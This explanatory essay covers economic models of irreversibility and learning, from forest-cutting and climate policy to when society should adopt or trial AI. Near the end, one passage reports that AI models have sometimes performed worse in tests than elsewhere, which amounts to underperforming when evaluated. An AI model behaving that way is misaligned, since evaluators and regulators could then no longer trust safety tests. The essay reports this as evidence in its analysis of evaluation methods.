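The classic result also depends on an absolute limit. Salanié and Treich show what changes without one by using costs that rise gradually in a version of Arrow and Fisher's problem. A forest owner cuts a share a of the forest now and a share b later, and x is the unknown value of the trees left standing. The owner pays an adjustment cost, C₁(b) + C₂(1 − a − b), instead of being barred from replanting or from cutting more than the whole forest.

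In this problem M is 0 and d = −C₂″/(C₁″ + C₂″). Whether learning raises or lowers a therefore depends on how d changes with b, which depends on the third derivatives of the costs. Learning lowers a if both third derivatives are negative, as in the classic case, raises a if both are positive, and has no effect if both are zero.

For example, suppose timber sells for 1 in both periods and x is either 0 or 1 with equal chance. C₂ is (a + b)²/2, so it depends only on the total area cut. A negative b means replanting. The three versions of C₁ in the table have the same slope and curvature at b = 0, but differ in whether replanting or further cutting becomes expensive faster.

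| Cost C₁(b) | Change that becomes expensive faster | Best a, no learning | Best a, perfect learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−b) + b − 1 | Replanting | 0.500 | 0.468 |
| b²/2 | Neither | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| e^b − b − 1 | Further cutting | 0.500 | 0.532 |

With an absolute ban on replanting and no cost C₁ on further cutting, an owner who expects to learn x should cut nothing now, while one who expects to learn nothing can cut 0.5 immediately without loss. This effect of learning is small in the first row, disappears in the second even though replanting is still costly, and reverses in the third. For learning to favour caution here, the cost of undoing exposure has to rise faster than the cost of adding to it.

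With some adjustment costs, expecting to learn does not change the initial choice. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, included a simple model of why investors hold money, based on the intuition that money leaves them free to buy other assets when news arrives. In Salanié and Treich's version, an investor holds a portfolio a, learns about returns, and switches to a portfolio b at a cost that depends on the size of the switch, b − a. If we describe the later choice by the amount switched, payoffs become separable, so expected learning does not change the initial portfolio, however high the transaction cost. Salanié and Treich trace the preference for money in Jones and Ostroy's model to limits on how much an investor can hold of each of the other assets.

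### Does learning favour flexible choices?

Salanié and Treich explain the sign of M + d_b in terms of the losses from mistakes. A mistake is a later choice that proves worse than another once x is known. The sum M + d_b is the rate at which the payoff becomes more sensitive to the rewritten choice as a rises. If it is positive, a higher a increases the loss from every mistake. A decision-maker who expects good information will make fewer mistakes and can more easily accept a larger loss from each one.

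We can check this with the firm that orders capital before learning whether the price of its product is 1 or 3. If it also hires workers before learning the price, it will hire too many when the price is 1 and too few when the price is 3. Either mistake costs it 1 if it has 16 units of capital and 1.25 if it has 25 units. Perfect learning prevents these losses, which are larger when the firm has more capital, so it favours having more capital.

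This interpretation conflicts with the usual intuition that learning favours flexible choices. Salanié and Treich read Jones and Ostroy as suggesting that a choice is more flexible if expected learning favours it. If that were the whole definition, we would have to work out the effect of learning before we could say which choice was flexible, and the claim that learning favours flexibility would be true by definition.

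But Jones and Ostroy's formal definition of flexibility, as Graham-Tomasi sets it out, does not mention learning. One position is more flexible than another if, for any given switching cost and in any state of the world, the decision-maker can reach everything from it that they could reach from the other, and perhaps more. The owner of a preserved site can keep it or develop it, but a developed site can only stay developed. Preservation is therefore more flexible by this definition, but whether learning favours it must be proved separately.

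But the definition often cannot rank two choices. When Narain and colleagues apply it to the firm, it does not distinguish between levels of capital, because the firm can hire any number of workers no matter what machinery it owns. They therefore measure flexibility by the range of output instead.

The ranking can also depend on the units of measurement. Suppose the price is 3 and the firm will tolerate a loss of up to 1 compared with hiring the best number of workers. With 16 units of capital it can hire anywhere from 4 to 16 workers, and with 25 units, from about 5.5 to 19. More capital widens the range in number of workers but narrows it as a share of the best number, from 44–178% to 49–169%. Salanié and Treich rewrite the problem to measure labour relative to the capital it works with, so they conclude that the choices learning favours seem less flexible. Narain and colleagues measure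 output and conclude the opposite about the same firm.

### How widely does the irreversibility effect hold?

Narain and colleagues argue that economists have given up on the irreversibility effect too easily. On their definition, the effect holds if expecting better information moves the best a towards the level that leaves the most flexibility for later, or at least does not move it further away. That level can be high or low. For the firm, it is the largest possible capital stock if labour cannot easily replace capital, and the smallest if it can. In both cases, expecting to learn moves the firm towards the most flexible level.

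*The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect*, a later version of the argument, adds that the effect holds if the value of information increases with flexibility. *Precautionary Effect and Variations of the Value of Information* (Gilotte and de Lara, 2005) gives a similar but more general condition, which is that expecting to learn lowers the initial action *a* if the signal is worth less at higher levels of *a*. This works because a decision-maker who expects a better signal maximises the same objective as one who does not, plus the value of the signal.

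Without learning, the firm does better with 16 units of capital, which earn a profit of 2, than with 25, which earn 1.875. Perfect information raises the profit from 16 units by 1, to 3, and the profit from 25 units by 1.25, to 3.125, so 25 units become the better choice.

Gilotte and de Lara's condition can hold for one signal without holding for every possible signal, so an analyst who knows which study is coming can check that study alone, even where Salanié and Treich would call the payoff ambiguous. The condition also covers cases in which today's choice affects the risk or the information. But the analyst still has to work out how the value of information changes with a.

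Having more options doesn't always make information more valuable. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, gives the example of a doctor treating an injured hand, which may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone displaced. At first the doctor can only apply a cast or do nothing. Adding surgery never lowers the value of information, because surgery replaces only the cast, and only when the doctor is confident that the bone is displaced. Adding gentle exercises can lower it, because they are a reasonable choice when the doctor is unsure whether the hand is broken, so news that shifts the doctor's belief only a little no longer changes the treatment.

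The same can happen to the company that earns $45 million from exposure and loses $100 million if the danger is severe. If it believes the chance of severe danger is 45%, a signal that moves that belief to 35% or 55% is worth $5 million. If the company could also run a pilot that earns $20 million and loses $40 million if the danger is severe, the signal would be worth only $3 million, because the pilot is worth $2 million without a signal but is not the best choice after either result.

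Whitmeyer shows that adding a single useful option raises the value of information for every belief and signal only if the new option takes over from just one existing option, as surgery does. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) proves more broadly that every signal is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another only if the first is equivalent to the second plus a separate decision, with the two payoffs added together. Most changes in exposure do not meet this requirement, but having 25 units of capital instead of 16 does, because it is like adding a second, smaller firm.

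### Which disagreements are real?

Part of the dispute is about words. Salanié and Treich would advise the firm in the worked example to buy more capital if it expects to learn the price, and so would Narain and colleagues. They differ only on whether to call that choice flexible.

Researchers also want different kinds of answer. In the dispute over whether Epstein's condition is necessary, Salanié and Treich want a general rule, while Narain and colleagues ask whether the effect appears in a particular problem. A narrower comparison can also make general results easier to get. Salanié and Treich find that learning usually has an ambiguous effect on someone consuming a stock of unknown size, but Louis Eeckhoudt, Gollier and Treich obtained some general results for that problem by comparing only perfect learning with none.

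The substantive disagreement is about how common the exceptions are. Narain and colleagues accept two exceptions, which they consider somewhat special: a payoff with several peaks, and a household that is reluctant to move consumption between periods. The second may not be rare, since the estimate of willingness to move consumption in *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* is well below the threshold of 1. Narain and colleagues reply that planners usually just add up an investment's benefits over time, and that the effect holds in this standard case.

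Ulph and Ulph's model is a counterexample that Narain and colleagues' 2002 paper does not discuss. The model's planner adds up benefits and damages. It cannot remove past emissions, so emitting nothing now leaves it the widest choice of total emissions later. Yet in the quadratic example, learning raises current emissions, moving them further from zero. The irreversibility effect therefore fails by Narain and colleagues' definition unless another measure of flexibility counts higher emissions as more flexible, and choosing a measure for that reason would bring back the circularity.

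Salanié and Treich's result does not show that exceptions are common in practice either. Most conceivable payoffs are ambiguous, but the ones people actually face may not be typical. The result does limit what we can learn from convenient models, and they advise caution in choosing the curves for a simulation. For example, if the limit on undoing emissions never matters, quadratic benefits and damages guarantee that learning will raise emissions, whatever numbers the modeller uses.

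## What do numerical climate models find?

Most researchers who add learning to calibrated climate models find that it barely changes how much it is best to cut emissions today. These models link an economy that emits greenhouse gases to a simplified climate, with many of the numbers fitted to data. Webster (2000), in *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy*, reviewed three early studies, by William Nordhaus, Kolstad, and Ulph and Ulph, and reported that learning had almost no effect in any of them. The small effect it did have was to increase current cuts in Nordhaus's results and reduce them in Ulph and Ulph's.

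Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* simulates a growth model in which the damage from warming is uncertain. Kolstad found that the irreversible build-up of greenhouse gas had no significant effect on the best policy. Narain and Fisher (1998), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, report that sunk costs did matter in these simulations, where the best policy was to invest less in pollution control if the investment could not be recovered.

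### Learning in the MIT climate model

Webster then ran a test with a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which divides the world economy into twelve regions, and added Nordhaus's estimate of the damage from warming. The full model takes too long to run many times, so Webster used simpler equations that reproduce its results to within about 1%.

The industrialised countries choose a policy twice:

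1. For 2010–2019, they limit the annual growth of their emissions. The strictest limit is 0%, which meets their Kyoto Protocol target in 2010, and the weakest is 1.4%, which is the same as no limit.
2. For 2020–2100, they choose a new limit between −0.8% and 1.2%, where 1.2% again means no limit.

The countries do not know how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, how quickly the oceans take up heat and carbon, or how much a given amount of warming costs. Each of the three has an 80% chance of being mild and a 20% chance of being severe, and the severe cost is eight times the mild one. In one scenario the countries learn all three values before 2020, and in the other they learn nothing.

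The best policy for the first decade was no limit on emissions, with or without learning. Learning changed only the later policy. There was an 80% chance that the countries would then allow higher emissions than they would have without learning, and a 14% chance that they would allow lower emissions.

Setting no limit is already the weakest policy available, so this test could only have shown learning making the policy stricter. But Webster tried many other assumptions, including discount rates from 0% to 10% and a first period of forty years, and the best policy was almost always the same with or without learning. In one case, Webster raised the chances of high warming and slow ocean uptake to 85% each. Learning then made stricter limits optimal in the first decade, but only if the chance of severe costs was between 95% and 97.5%. Those probabilities are far from what experts believed.

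### Why the effect is so small

Webster attributes the result to weak links between the two periods. If emitting more today doesn't change the cost of emitting slightly more or less later, payoffs are separable, and expecting to learn can affect today's choice only if that choice limits later ones.

The links are weak partly because of the damage function. Warming rises roughly with the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, so each extra unit adds less warming. But damage rises faster than warming, so each extra degree does more harm. These effects nearly cancel. If damage rises with the square of warming and the pre-industrial concentration was 280 parts per million, the damage from one more part per million varies by less than 4% between 600 and 900 parts per million. In that case, a tonne emitted later does about the same harm regardless of how much people emitted earlier.

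Kolstad and Nordhaus offered another explanation, that one period's emissions barely change a stock that decays so slowly. We can test this in the quadratic climate example by changing the length of the first period. Here a and b are emissions per year, severity is still 0.5 or 1.5, and we scale the damage so that a planner who learns nothing always emits 0.333 per year.

| First period's share of total time | Best a, no learning | Best a, perfect learning | Severity above which the planner would want to undo emissions of 0.333 |
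|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.333 | 0.373 | 15 |
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.364 | 3 |
| 90% | 0.333 | 0.343 | 1.7 |

A short first period makes it much less likely that the planner will want to remove gas from the air, which helps explain why irreversibility didn't matter in the early models. It doesn't explain why learning had so little effect. With a short first period, today's emissions have less influence on the later decision, but today's benefits are smaller too, so the balance between them hardly changes.

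Webster also strengthened the link between the periods, by assuming that strict policy today encourages inventions that make later cuts cheaper. When this link was strong, learning changed the best first-period policy over a wide range of beliefs:

- If severe costs were unlikely, learning still had no effect.
- If they were moderately likely, learning called for stricter limits.
- If they were very likely, learning called for weaker limits.

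The company with customers followed the same pattern. Early cuts make later cuts cheaper, so they are a good investment only if the countries cut deeply later. When severe costs are moderately likely, countries that learn nothing would make few later cuts. The chance of learning makes early cuts more valuable, because bad news would lead the countries to cut deeply. When severe costs are very likely, the countries would cut deeply even without learning, so the chance of good news that makes deep cuts unnecessary reduces the value of cutting early.

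Webster argues that whether learning favours caution depends on which regret the countries should expect. If damage will probably be low but might be very high, they will mostly regret having done too little, so learning favours caution. This does not always hold, because in the quadratic example with a 1% chance of very severe damage, learning favoured caution only when the planner could not remove gas.

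### Was logarithmic utility responsible?

Gollier and colleagues suspected that logarithmic utility and the lack of any limit on undoing emissions explained the result, but they left it to further research to test this with a model closer to Nordhaus's.

Their explanation could work in a climate model, but for a slightly different reason than with their toxic good. Suppose emissions are a today and b later, and consumption is a today and b × e^(−x(a + b)) later, so that each unit of gas destroys a fixed percentage of later consumption. With logarithmic utility, later welfare is log b − x(a + b). Each unit of gas then reduces welfare by the same amount, whatever the total, so payoffs are separable and learning cannot change the best choice of a. If x is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, the planner should emit 1 unit today with or without learning.

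But a different utility function doesn't necessarily restore a large effect. With relative risk aversion of 2, perfect learning raises the best a in this example by less than 2%, from 0.400 to 0.407.

Webster's results also count against logarithmic utility as the main cause. Learning made almost no difference in that model, even though its countries minimise the total discounted loss of consumption and so value an extra dollar the same however rich they are.

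Some of the evidence that Gollier and colleagues wanted to explain may not concern the effect of expecting to learn. They cite Alan Manne and Richard Richels, along with Nordhaus, as finding that learning matters little. But according to Webster, Manne and Richels compared a planner who knows the truth from the start with one who learns it later. That comparison shows how much worse off a planner is for being uncertain today.

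The other half of the suggestion has more support. Kolstad found that the limit on undoing emissions rarely mattered, and so did Ulph and Ulph.

### When emissions can trigger a catastrophe

In many models, emissions affect how much damage warming does but not the chance of a catastrophe. Narain and Fisher built a numerical model in which more greenhouse gas makes a catastrophe more likely. Society divides a fixed income between consumption, which causes emissions, and equipment that reduces them. Society learns whether catastrophic damage is high or low only when the catastrophe happens.

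They changed how easily society could turn the equipment back into consumption, and how quickly the gas decayed. The table shows how consumption changed, with lower consumption meaning more precaution.

| | Equipment harder to convert back | Gas decays more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | No change | Falls |
| Learning, fixed chance of catastrophe | Mostly rises, by less than 1% | Falls |
| Learning, chance rises with the stock of gas | No change | Falls further |

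When they made both changes together, the effect of the gas was stronger. They concluded that society should invest more in cutting emissions, contrary to what Kolstad's results implied.

These results are weak evidence about learning. Slower decay lowered consumption even when society learned nothing, because gas that lasts longer does more harm. Each comparison also varies irreversibility but not learning, so it doesn't show how much of the extra caution comes from expecting to learn. The parameters are illustrative, and even the "irreversible" cases were partly reversible. Society could still convert half of its equipment back into consumption, and 30% of the gas decayed each period instead of 50%.

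The ranking of the effects also changed in later work. *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility* (Fisher and Narain, 2003) uses a two-period model and again finds that society should invest more in pollution control if its emissions affect the chance of damage, however irreversible the equipment or the gas. But the strongest effect now comes from sunk investment, which favours spending less on pollution control today. The two versions still agree on the direction of each effect in most cases.

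### Valuable information that changes nothing today

Nordhaus and Popp (1997), in *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?*, estimated what society would gain by learning about climate change sooner. They used PRICE, a version of earlier climate-economy models that assigns probabilities to the unknowns. They estimated that getting the answers sooner is worth between $1 billion and $2 billion for each year gained. Knowing the damage from warming and the cost of cutting emissions would account for 75% of the value of better knowledge.

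We can use these figures to justify spending on research, but not to decide whether to emit more or less while we wait for the results. Suppose the benefits of emissions are a − a²/2 now and b − b²/2 later, and each unit emitted does damage x, which is either 0.1 or 0.9 with equal chance. Without learning, the planner emits 0.5 in each period and gets an expected total payoff of 0.25. With perfect learning before the second period, the planner still emits 0.5 now, but later emits 0.9 if x is 0.1 and 0.1 if x is 0.9. Learning raises the expected total payoff by almost a third, to 0.33, without changing today's best choice.

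Learning can also be worth little and still completely change the best decision. If developing the wild site now earns an extra $0.99 million this period, developing is worth $3.99 million in total, compared with $4 million for waiting to learn the site's value. Learning is worth only $10,000 to the owner, but it changes the best decision from developing the whole site to developing none of it.

In the example with constant damage per unit, information is worth 0.08 however much the planner emits today, whereas the site owner gives up all of its value by developing now. A research agency wants to know how much information is worth, but a regulator deciding what to allow today needs to know how much of that value each option would destroy.

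### Falling carbon prices and narrower forecasts

More recent models describe risk in more detail, but their main results are often about other questions. Daniel, Litterman and Wagner built a model called EZ-Climate to calculate the best price on carbon emissions. They find that the price should start high and then, on average, fall as people learn how bad the damage will be. Part of the price is a premium for risk, which shrinks as uncertainty falls.

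The price falls between an earlier date and a later one in a world where people learn. This doesn't show that learning justifies a high price today, because today's best price might be higher or lower if the uncertainty never shrank.

*Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (2023) combines Nordhaus's model, DICE, with a climate model called FaIR, and runs them with many sets of climate assumptions that fit past observations and the IPCC's assessed ranges. Narrowing the range of assumptions gives more precise estimates of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide and of how fast to cut emissions. Policymakers could use those estimates once they have better knowledge of the climate, but if they only expect to gain that knowledge later, they must still choose today's emissions using the full range.

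### Applying the results to other technologies

The effect is small in climate models because damage is nearly proportional to the stock of gas and early emissions do little to change the cost of later cuts, so the result is not evidence of a small effect elsewhere. Webster concluded that the models of the time could not be used to settle the question even for the climate, because they left out some of the links most likely to matter, such as induced innovation and a possible shift in ocean currents.

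We can apply the reasoning behind the climate results to other technologies. If a technology's harm is proportional to its use and a regulator can stop that use at any time, expecting to learn should have little effect on how much use to allow now. If early use builds up skills, equipment or customers that make later use more valuable, expecting to learn can justify allowing much more or much less use now.

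The speed of adoption matters too. In the table with different first periods, if a tenth of the time has passed when the news arrives, the planner wants to undo past emissions only if the danger proves fifteen times as severe as expected, but if nine-tenths has passed, the danger need only be 1.7 times as severe. A technology that spreads widely before anyone has studied its effects is closer to the second case, so irreversibility could matter much more for it than it did in the climate models.

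## What changes when using AI is how its harms are discovered?

In the climate models, scientists learn about the danger as time passes, no matter how much gas people emit. But if people can discover AI's harms only by using it, limiting its use also delays learning about them. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2025 that the only appropriate way to address AI's risks is to "ship product and learn".

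In 2023, an open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's paper, argues that the case for such a pause depends on what people could learn about the harms during it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people will learn about the harms as time passes, even without using AI, whereas Gans assumes that they can learn only by using it, and he often reaches the opposite conclusion.

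### When time reveals the danger

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one, such as generative AI, that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. A risk-neutral planner decides when each sector should adopt it.

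The planner learns by waiting. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever come, and that if one is coming, it has about a 5% chance of arriving each year. Each year without a disaster lowers the 20%, to 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption that this learning doesn't depend on use by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

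A sector should adopt the new technology once

extra output this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × long-run loss if it cannot.

If every sector could switch back to the old technology, the right-hand side would be zero, and society should use the new technology as soon as it was more productive. The only reason to wait is the risk that some sectors could not switch back. As the chance of a disaster falls, adoption becomes worthwhile in sectors where the damage would be greater, so adoption is gradual.

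Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an old technology that improves by 2% a year and a new one that starts out equally productive. Half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it after a disaster, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The planner discounts the future at 4% a year. The table shows what share of sectors should use the new technology under these assumptions.

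| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of a disaster | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so after the first few decades, society should adopt the faster-growing technology more slowly. A loss that starts at $1 million a year is worth $71 million today if it grows by 2.6% a year, but $500 million if it grows by 3.8%. The long-run benefits grow too, but society keeps most of them even if it waits a few years, whereas a sector that gets stuck with the technology suffers the damage forever.

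The size of this effect depends on how close the 3.8% growth rate is to the 4% discount rate. If the planner discounts the future at 5% instead, the order reverses, and the faster-growing technology should reach every sector sooner, after about 32 years compared with about 36 for the slower-growing one.

The result also depends on how damage grows. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show in their *Online Appendix* that if the damage stays constant as the technology improves, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The same is true in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output from the new technology. They think many of the feared harms of AI would grow with its capabilities.

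In this model, private firms would adopt the new technology too early if they bore only part of the damage. Sectors might also adopt it in the wrong order, since AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for a social media company and disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a time.

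### When only use reveals the harm

Gans compares what a society should do if it expects to learn about AI's harms with what it should do if it expects to learn nothing, a case Acemoglu and Lensman do not calculate. In Gans's two-period model, society chooses how much AI to use now (a) and later (b), each between 0 and 1. Each unit of use brings a benefit B and, if AI is harmful, does damage D > B. The probability today that AI is harmful is μ, and the planner discounts second-period payoffs by a factor δ.

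If AI is harmful, the planner discovers this before the second period with probability a, the level of use as a share of the maximum. The planner is therefore certain to discover any harm if society uses AI fully, and learns nothing if society doesn't use it. If the planner finds no harm, the probability that AI is harmful falls from μ to μ(1 − a)/(1 − μa). For example, if μ is 20% and society uses AI at half the maximum level, finding no harm lowers the probability to 11%.

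Suppose B = 1, D = 4 and δ = 0.9. Without learning, using AI is worthwhile only if μ is below B/D, or 25%. Gans calls a planner optimistic if μ is below that level and pessimistic if it is above.

If society can stop using AI once it proves harmful, an optimistic planner should use it fully straight away, with or without learning. But learning can persuade a pessimistic planner to use AI fully instead of not at all. If μ is 30%, full use brings an expected loss of 0.2 now. There is also a 70% chance that it will show AI to be safe, and safe use in the second period is worth 0.9 today, so the expected gain is 0.63. In general, full use is worthwhile if

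μ < (1 + δ)B / (D + δB),

which is 39% here. This assumes that the harm does not end all later choice.

A small trial would not help this planner. If use is 22% or less, finding no harm would still leave μ above 25%, so the planner would not use AI later. Above 22%, each extra unit of use improves the later decision by more than the expected loss from that use, so the best choice is either full use or none.

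Now suppose that society cannot reduce its use of AI, so b cannot be smaller than a. If the planner would use AI fully after finding no harm, the expected payoff is

(a + δ)(B − μD) + δμ(D − B) × a(1 − a).

The first part is the payoff from using AI at level a now and fully later, whatever the planner finds. The second part is the gain from being able to hold back if the planner discovers harm. It includes the factor a because more use makes discovery more likely, and the factor 1 − a because the planner can only avoid use that has not yet begun. Their product, a(1 − a), is greatest at one half. It is zero at no use, because the planner discovers nothing, and at full use, because the discovery comes too late to prevent anything.

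Setting the slope of the payoff to zero gives

a = 1/2 + (B − μD) / (2δμ(D − B)),

up to a maximum of 1. A pessimistic planner must also check that this is better than using no AI at all.

| Chance that AI is harmful, μ | Best a, no learning | Best a, learning by doing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.69 |
| 24% | 1 | 0.53 |
| 26% | 0 | 0.47 |
| 28% | 0 | 0.42 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 |

When μ is 20%, a planner who couldn't learn would use AI fully, but the prospect of learning makes it better to use somewhat less. At 26%, a planner who couldn't learn would not use AI at all, but with learning, some use is worthwhile because it might show that AI is safe. At 30%, the formula gives a level of use, a, of 0.38, but that much use has an expected payoff of −0.07, so using none is better. The best a drops from about 0.41 to 0 when μ reaches 28.6%.

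Three results in Gans's 2024 manuscript do not follow from its equations. The threshold for reversible use has D − δB in the denominator, which would make full use worthwhile up to μ = 61%. The formula for irreversible use gives 0.94 instead of 0.69 when μ is 20%. Gans also recommends some irreversible use up to μ = 33%, without comparing its payoff with that of no use. Correcting these errors changes the numbers but not the general case for faster adoption. In the published version, Gans still finds that case stronger if society can reverse adoption.

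### Doing and waiting compared

Gans also puts Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption into the same two-period model. Suppose that if AI is harmful, a laboratory has a 50% chance of discovering the harm before the second period, however much people use AI. The table compares the best value of a under each kind of learning.

| | Optimistic planner, μ = 20% | Pessimistic planner, μ = 26% |
|---|---|---|
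| No learning | 1 | 0 |
| Learning by waiting, reversible use | 1 | 0 |
| Learning by waiting, irreversible use | 0 | 0 |
| Learning by doing, reversible use | 1 | 1 |
| Learning by doing, irreversible use | 0.69 | 0.47 |

Learning by waiting has no effect if use is reversible, just as it had none on the owner who could restore a developed site at no cost. If use is irreversible, the optimistic planner should wait. A unit of use now brings an expected gain of 0.2, but an expected loss of 0.27 from the 10% chance that the laboratory will discover harm and society will be unable to stop using that unit. Waiting would not be justified if the laboratory had less than a 37% chance of discovering harm if it exists.

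When people learn from irreversible use, the direction depends on today's belief, as it did for the company with customers.

If the planner can reduce the damage, for example by improving cyber-security, learning becomes less important. In the irreversible case with μ = 20%, reducing the damage D from 4 to 3 raises the best a from 0.69 to 1. Gans therefore finds that preparing to limit harm partly substitutes for using AI quickly to learn about it.

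### How many people have to use it?

Gans's planner can be certain of discovering harm only if AI use reaches its maximum. If a trial with a small share of the population could reveal the same harm, the planner would have much less reason to use AI widely in order to learn. The next table shows the best a in the same examples if the chance of discovering harm rises evenly with use and reaches 100% once a given share of people use AI.

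| Share of use needed to be sure of discovering harm | μ = 20%, reversible | μ = 20%, irreversible | μ = 26%, reversible | μ = 26%, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If 1% is enough, the pessimistic planner should run only the trial, even if use is reversible. An optimistic planner should also run only the trial if use is irreversible. Learning by doing then favours some use over none, but not rapid adoption.

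Guerreiro and colleagues build limited trials into their model. A larger trial is more likely to produce information, but the first users raise that chance the most. For example, a trial with a quarter of the users needed to guarantee a result might have a 50% chance of producing one. If AI is too risky to release immediately, a small trial is always worthwhile in this model, because trials have no fixed cost and the result might change the decision.

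Under the best policy in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the regulator first decides whether to allow full release or require a limited trial, then uses the trial's result to approve the system or withdraw it. A tax on the damage works less well when developers underestimate the harm, because they also underestimate the tax they will owe. They cite Project Glasswing as a real example of a limited trial, in which Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about possible risks before wider deployment.

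They treat irreversible release as a special case in which only the first period matters. A trial then has no value, so the regulator should allow or forbid release based on expected benefits and harms. This is a very strong kind of irreversibility. If a trial commits only its participants, as in the table above, its results can still protect everyone else.

Many technologies will involve some learning by waiting and some by doing, as in a model by Koh and Sanguanmoo.

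### Learning by cutting back

Learning by doing does not always favour more exposure, as van Wijnbergen and Willems show in *Optimal learning on climate change* (2015). The planner in their model does not know whether greenhouse gases or natural causes, such as solar activity, are warming the planet. To find out, the planner has to change emissions and see whether the warming changes too.

In one of their examples, warming in each period is either 7 times emissions or fixed at 2 regardless of emissions. Random weather adds or subtracts up to 0.6. If emissions are 0.286, both explanations predict warming of 2, so the planner learns nothing about which is correct. A planner who thinks the two explanations are equally likely and ignores learning would choose exactly this level of emissions.

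Cutting emissions to 0.122 should reduce the warming to about 0.85 if people are causing it and leave it at about 2 if they are not. The cut has a 96% chance of revealing the cause, and it is the planner's best choice once we count the value of that information. Someone already certain that people are causing the warming would emit 0.143, which is more than the sceptical planner should emit in this case.

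A large enough increase in emissions would be as informative as the cut. Van Wijnbergen and Willems prefer the cut because people cannot take emissions back. In their equations, though, the limit on removing emitted gas never matters, because the planner would still want to emit something after bad news. The cut is better there because the supply of fuel is finite. If the planner burns more now and then learns that emissions are harmless, less fuel will be left to use.

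This makes the preference for cutting emissions fairly weak in the example. Raising them to 0.457 would certainly reveal the cause and still yield about 85% of the cut's gain in expected welfare.

Van Wijnbergen and Willems cite acid rain as a case where cutting emissions settled a dispute. When lakes and streams in Norway became acidic in the 1960s, people disagreed about whether pollution was responsible. Governments cut sulphur emissions anyway, and several years later the water had become less acidic. A similar experiment on the climate would need about 15 years of data.

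In these cases, people learn from a change in exposure, which can be an increase or a decrease. Expanding the use of an AI system that few people have tried may be the only way to see its wider effects. But if most people already use it, a regulator could also learn by withdrawing it from some schools or workplaces and comparing them with the rest.

### Which AI harms need wide use to appear?

Gans's argument for faster adoption applies only to harms that people could not discover from tests or small trials. Economic Policy gives misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Other harms come from the model's own behaviour, and developers can discover many of these earlier.

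*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tests how well developers can forecast such behaviour. The researchers simulated use of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and predicted how often it would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They fixed the predictions for their main analysis before looking at results from real use, but they had updated the method after the model's release. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual ones.

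That is accurate enough to identify many common problems before release, but not to decide whether a rate is acceptable when it is close to the limit. The researchers also used an AI model to label misbehaviour in both the simulated and the real conversations, so it could have missed the same kinds of harm in both.

Rare failures take more use to discover, but usually not full deployment. Suppose a system fails dangerously once in a million uses. A trial with 10,000 uses has a 1% chance of showing the failure, while one with 3 million uses has a 95% chance. If full deployment means a billion uses, the larger trial is only 0.3% of that. The chance of discovery would keep rising roughly in proportion to use up to full deployment, as Gans assumes, only if the failure were about a thousand times rarer.

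Developers may not need to see a rare failure to predict it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the probability that each test query produces a given behaviour to estimate how risks grow with the scale of deployment. Developers could take these queries from past use or a small trial. The method works less well if attackers adapt to the new model, or if the model's abilities lead people to use it in new ways.

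Bengio and colleagues conclude that current laboratory tests do not reliably show what models can do or how they tend to behave. In experiments, models have sometimes performed worse in tests than elsewhere. Some error-prone models also scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, which suggests that certain harms appear only in deployment.

But harms that appear only in deployment may not require wide deployment to discover. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes failures that testing before release can miss because they affect people outside the early users or appear only after long use. A trial could reveal many of these failures if it included the people affected and lasted long enough. Adding millions of people similar to the early users for a few weeks would help much less.

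*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and AI, and concludes that testing models is necessary but cannot by itself anticipate the ways AI most often harms children in these reports. This is good evidence that developers need to study how children use AI. It is weaker evidence for rapid adoption, because public incident reports leave out harms that developers caught in testing, and they do not show how many children would have had to use a system before someone noticed the problem.

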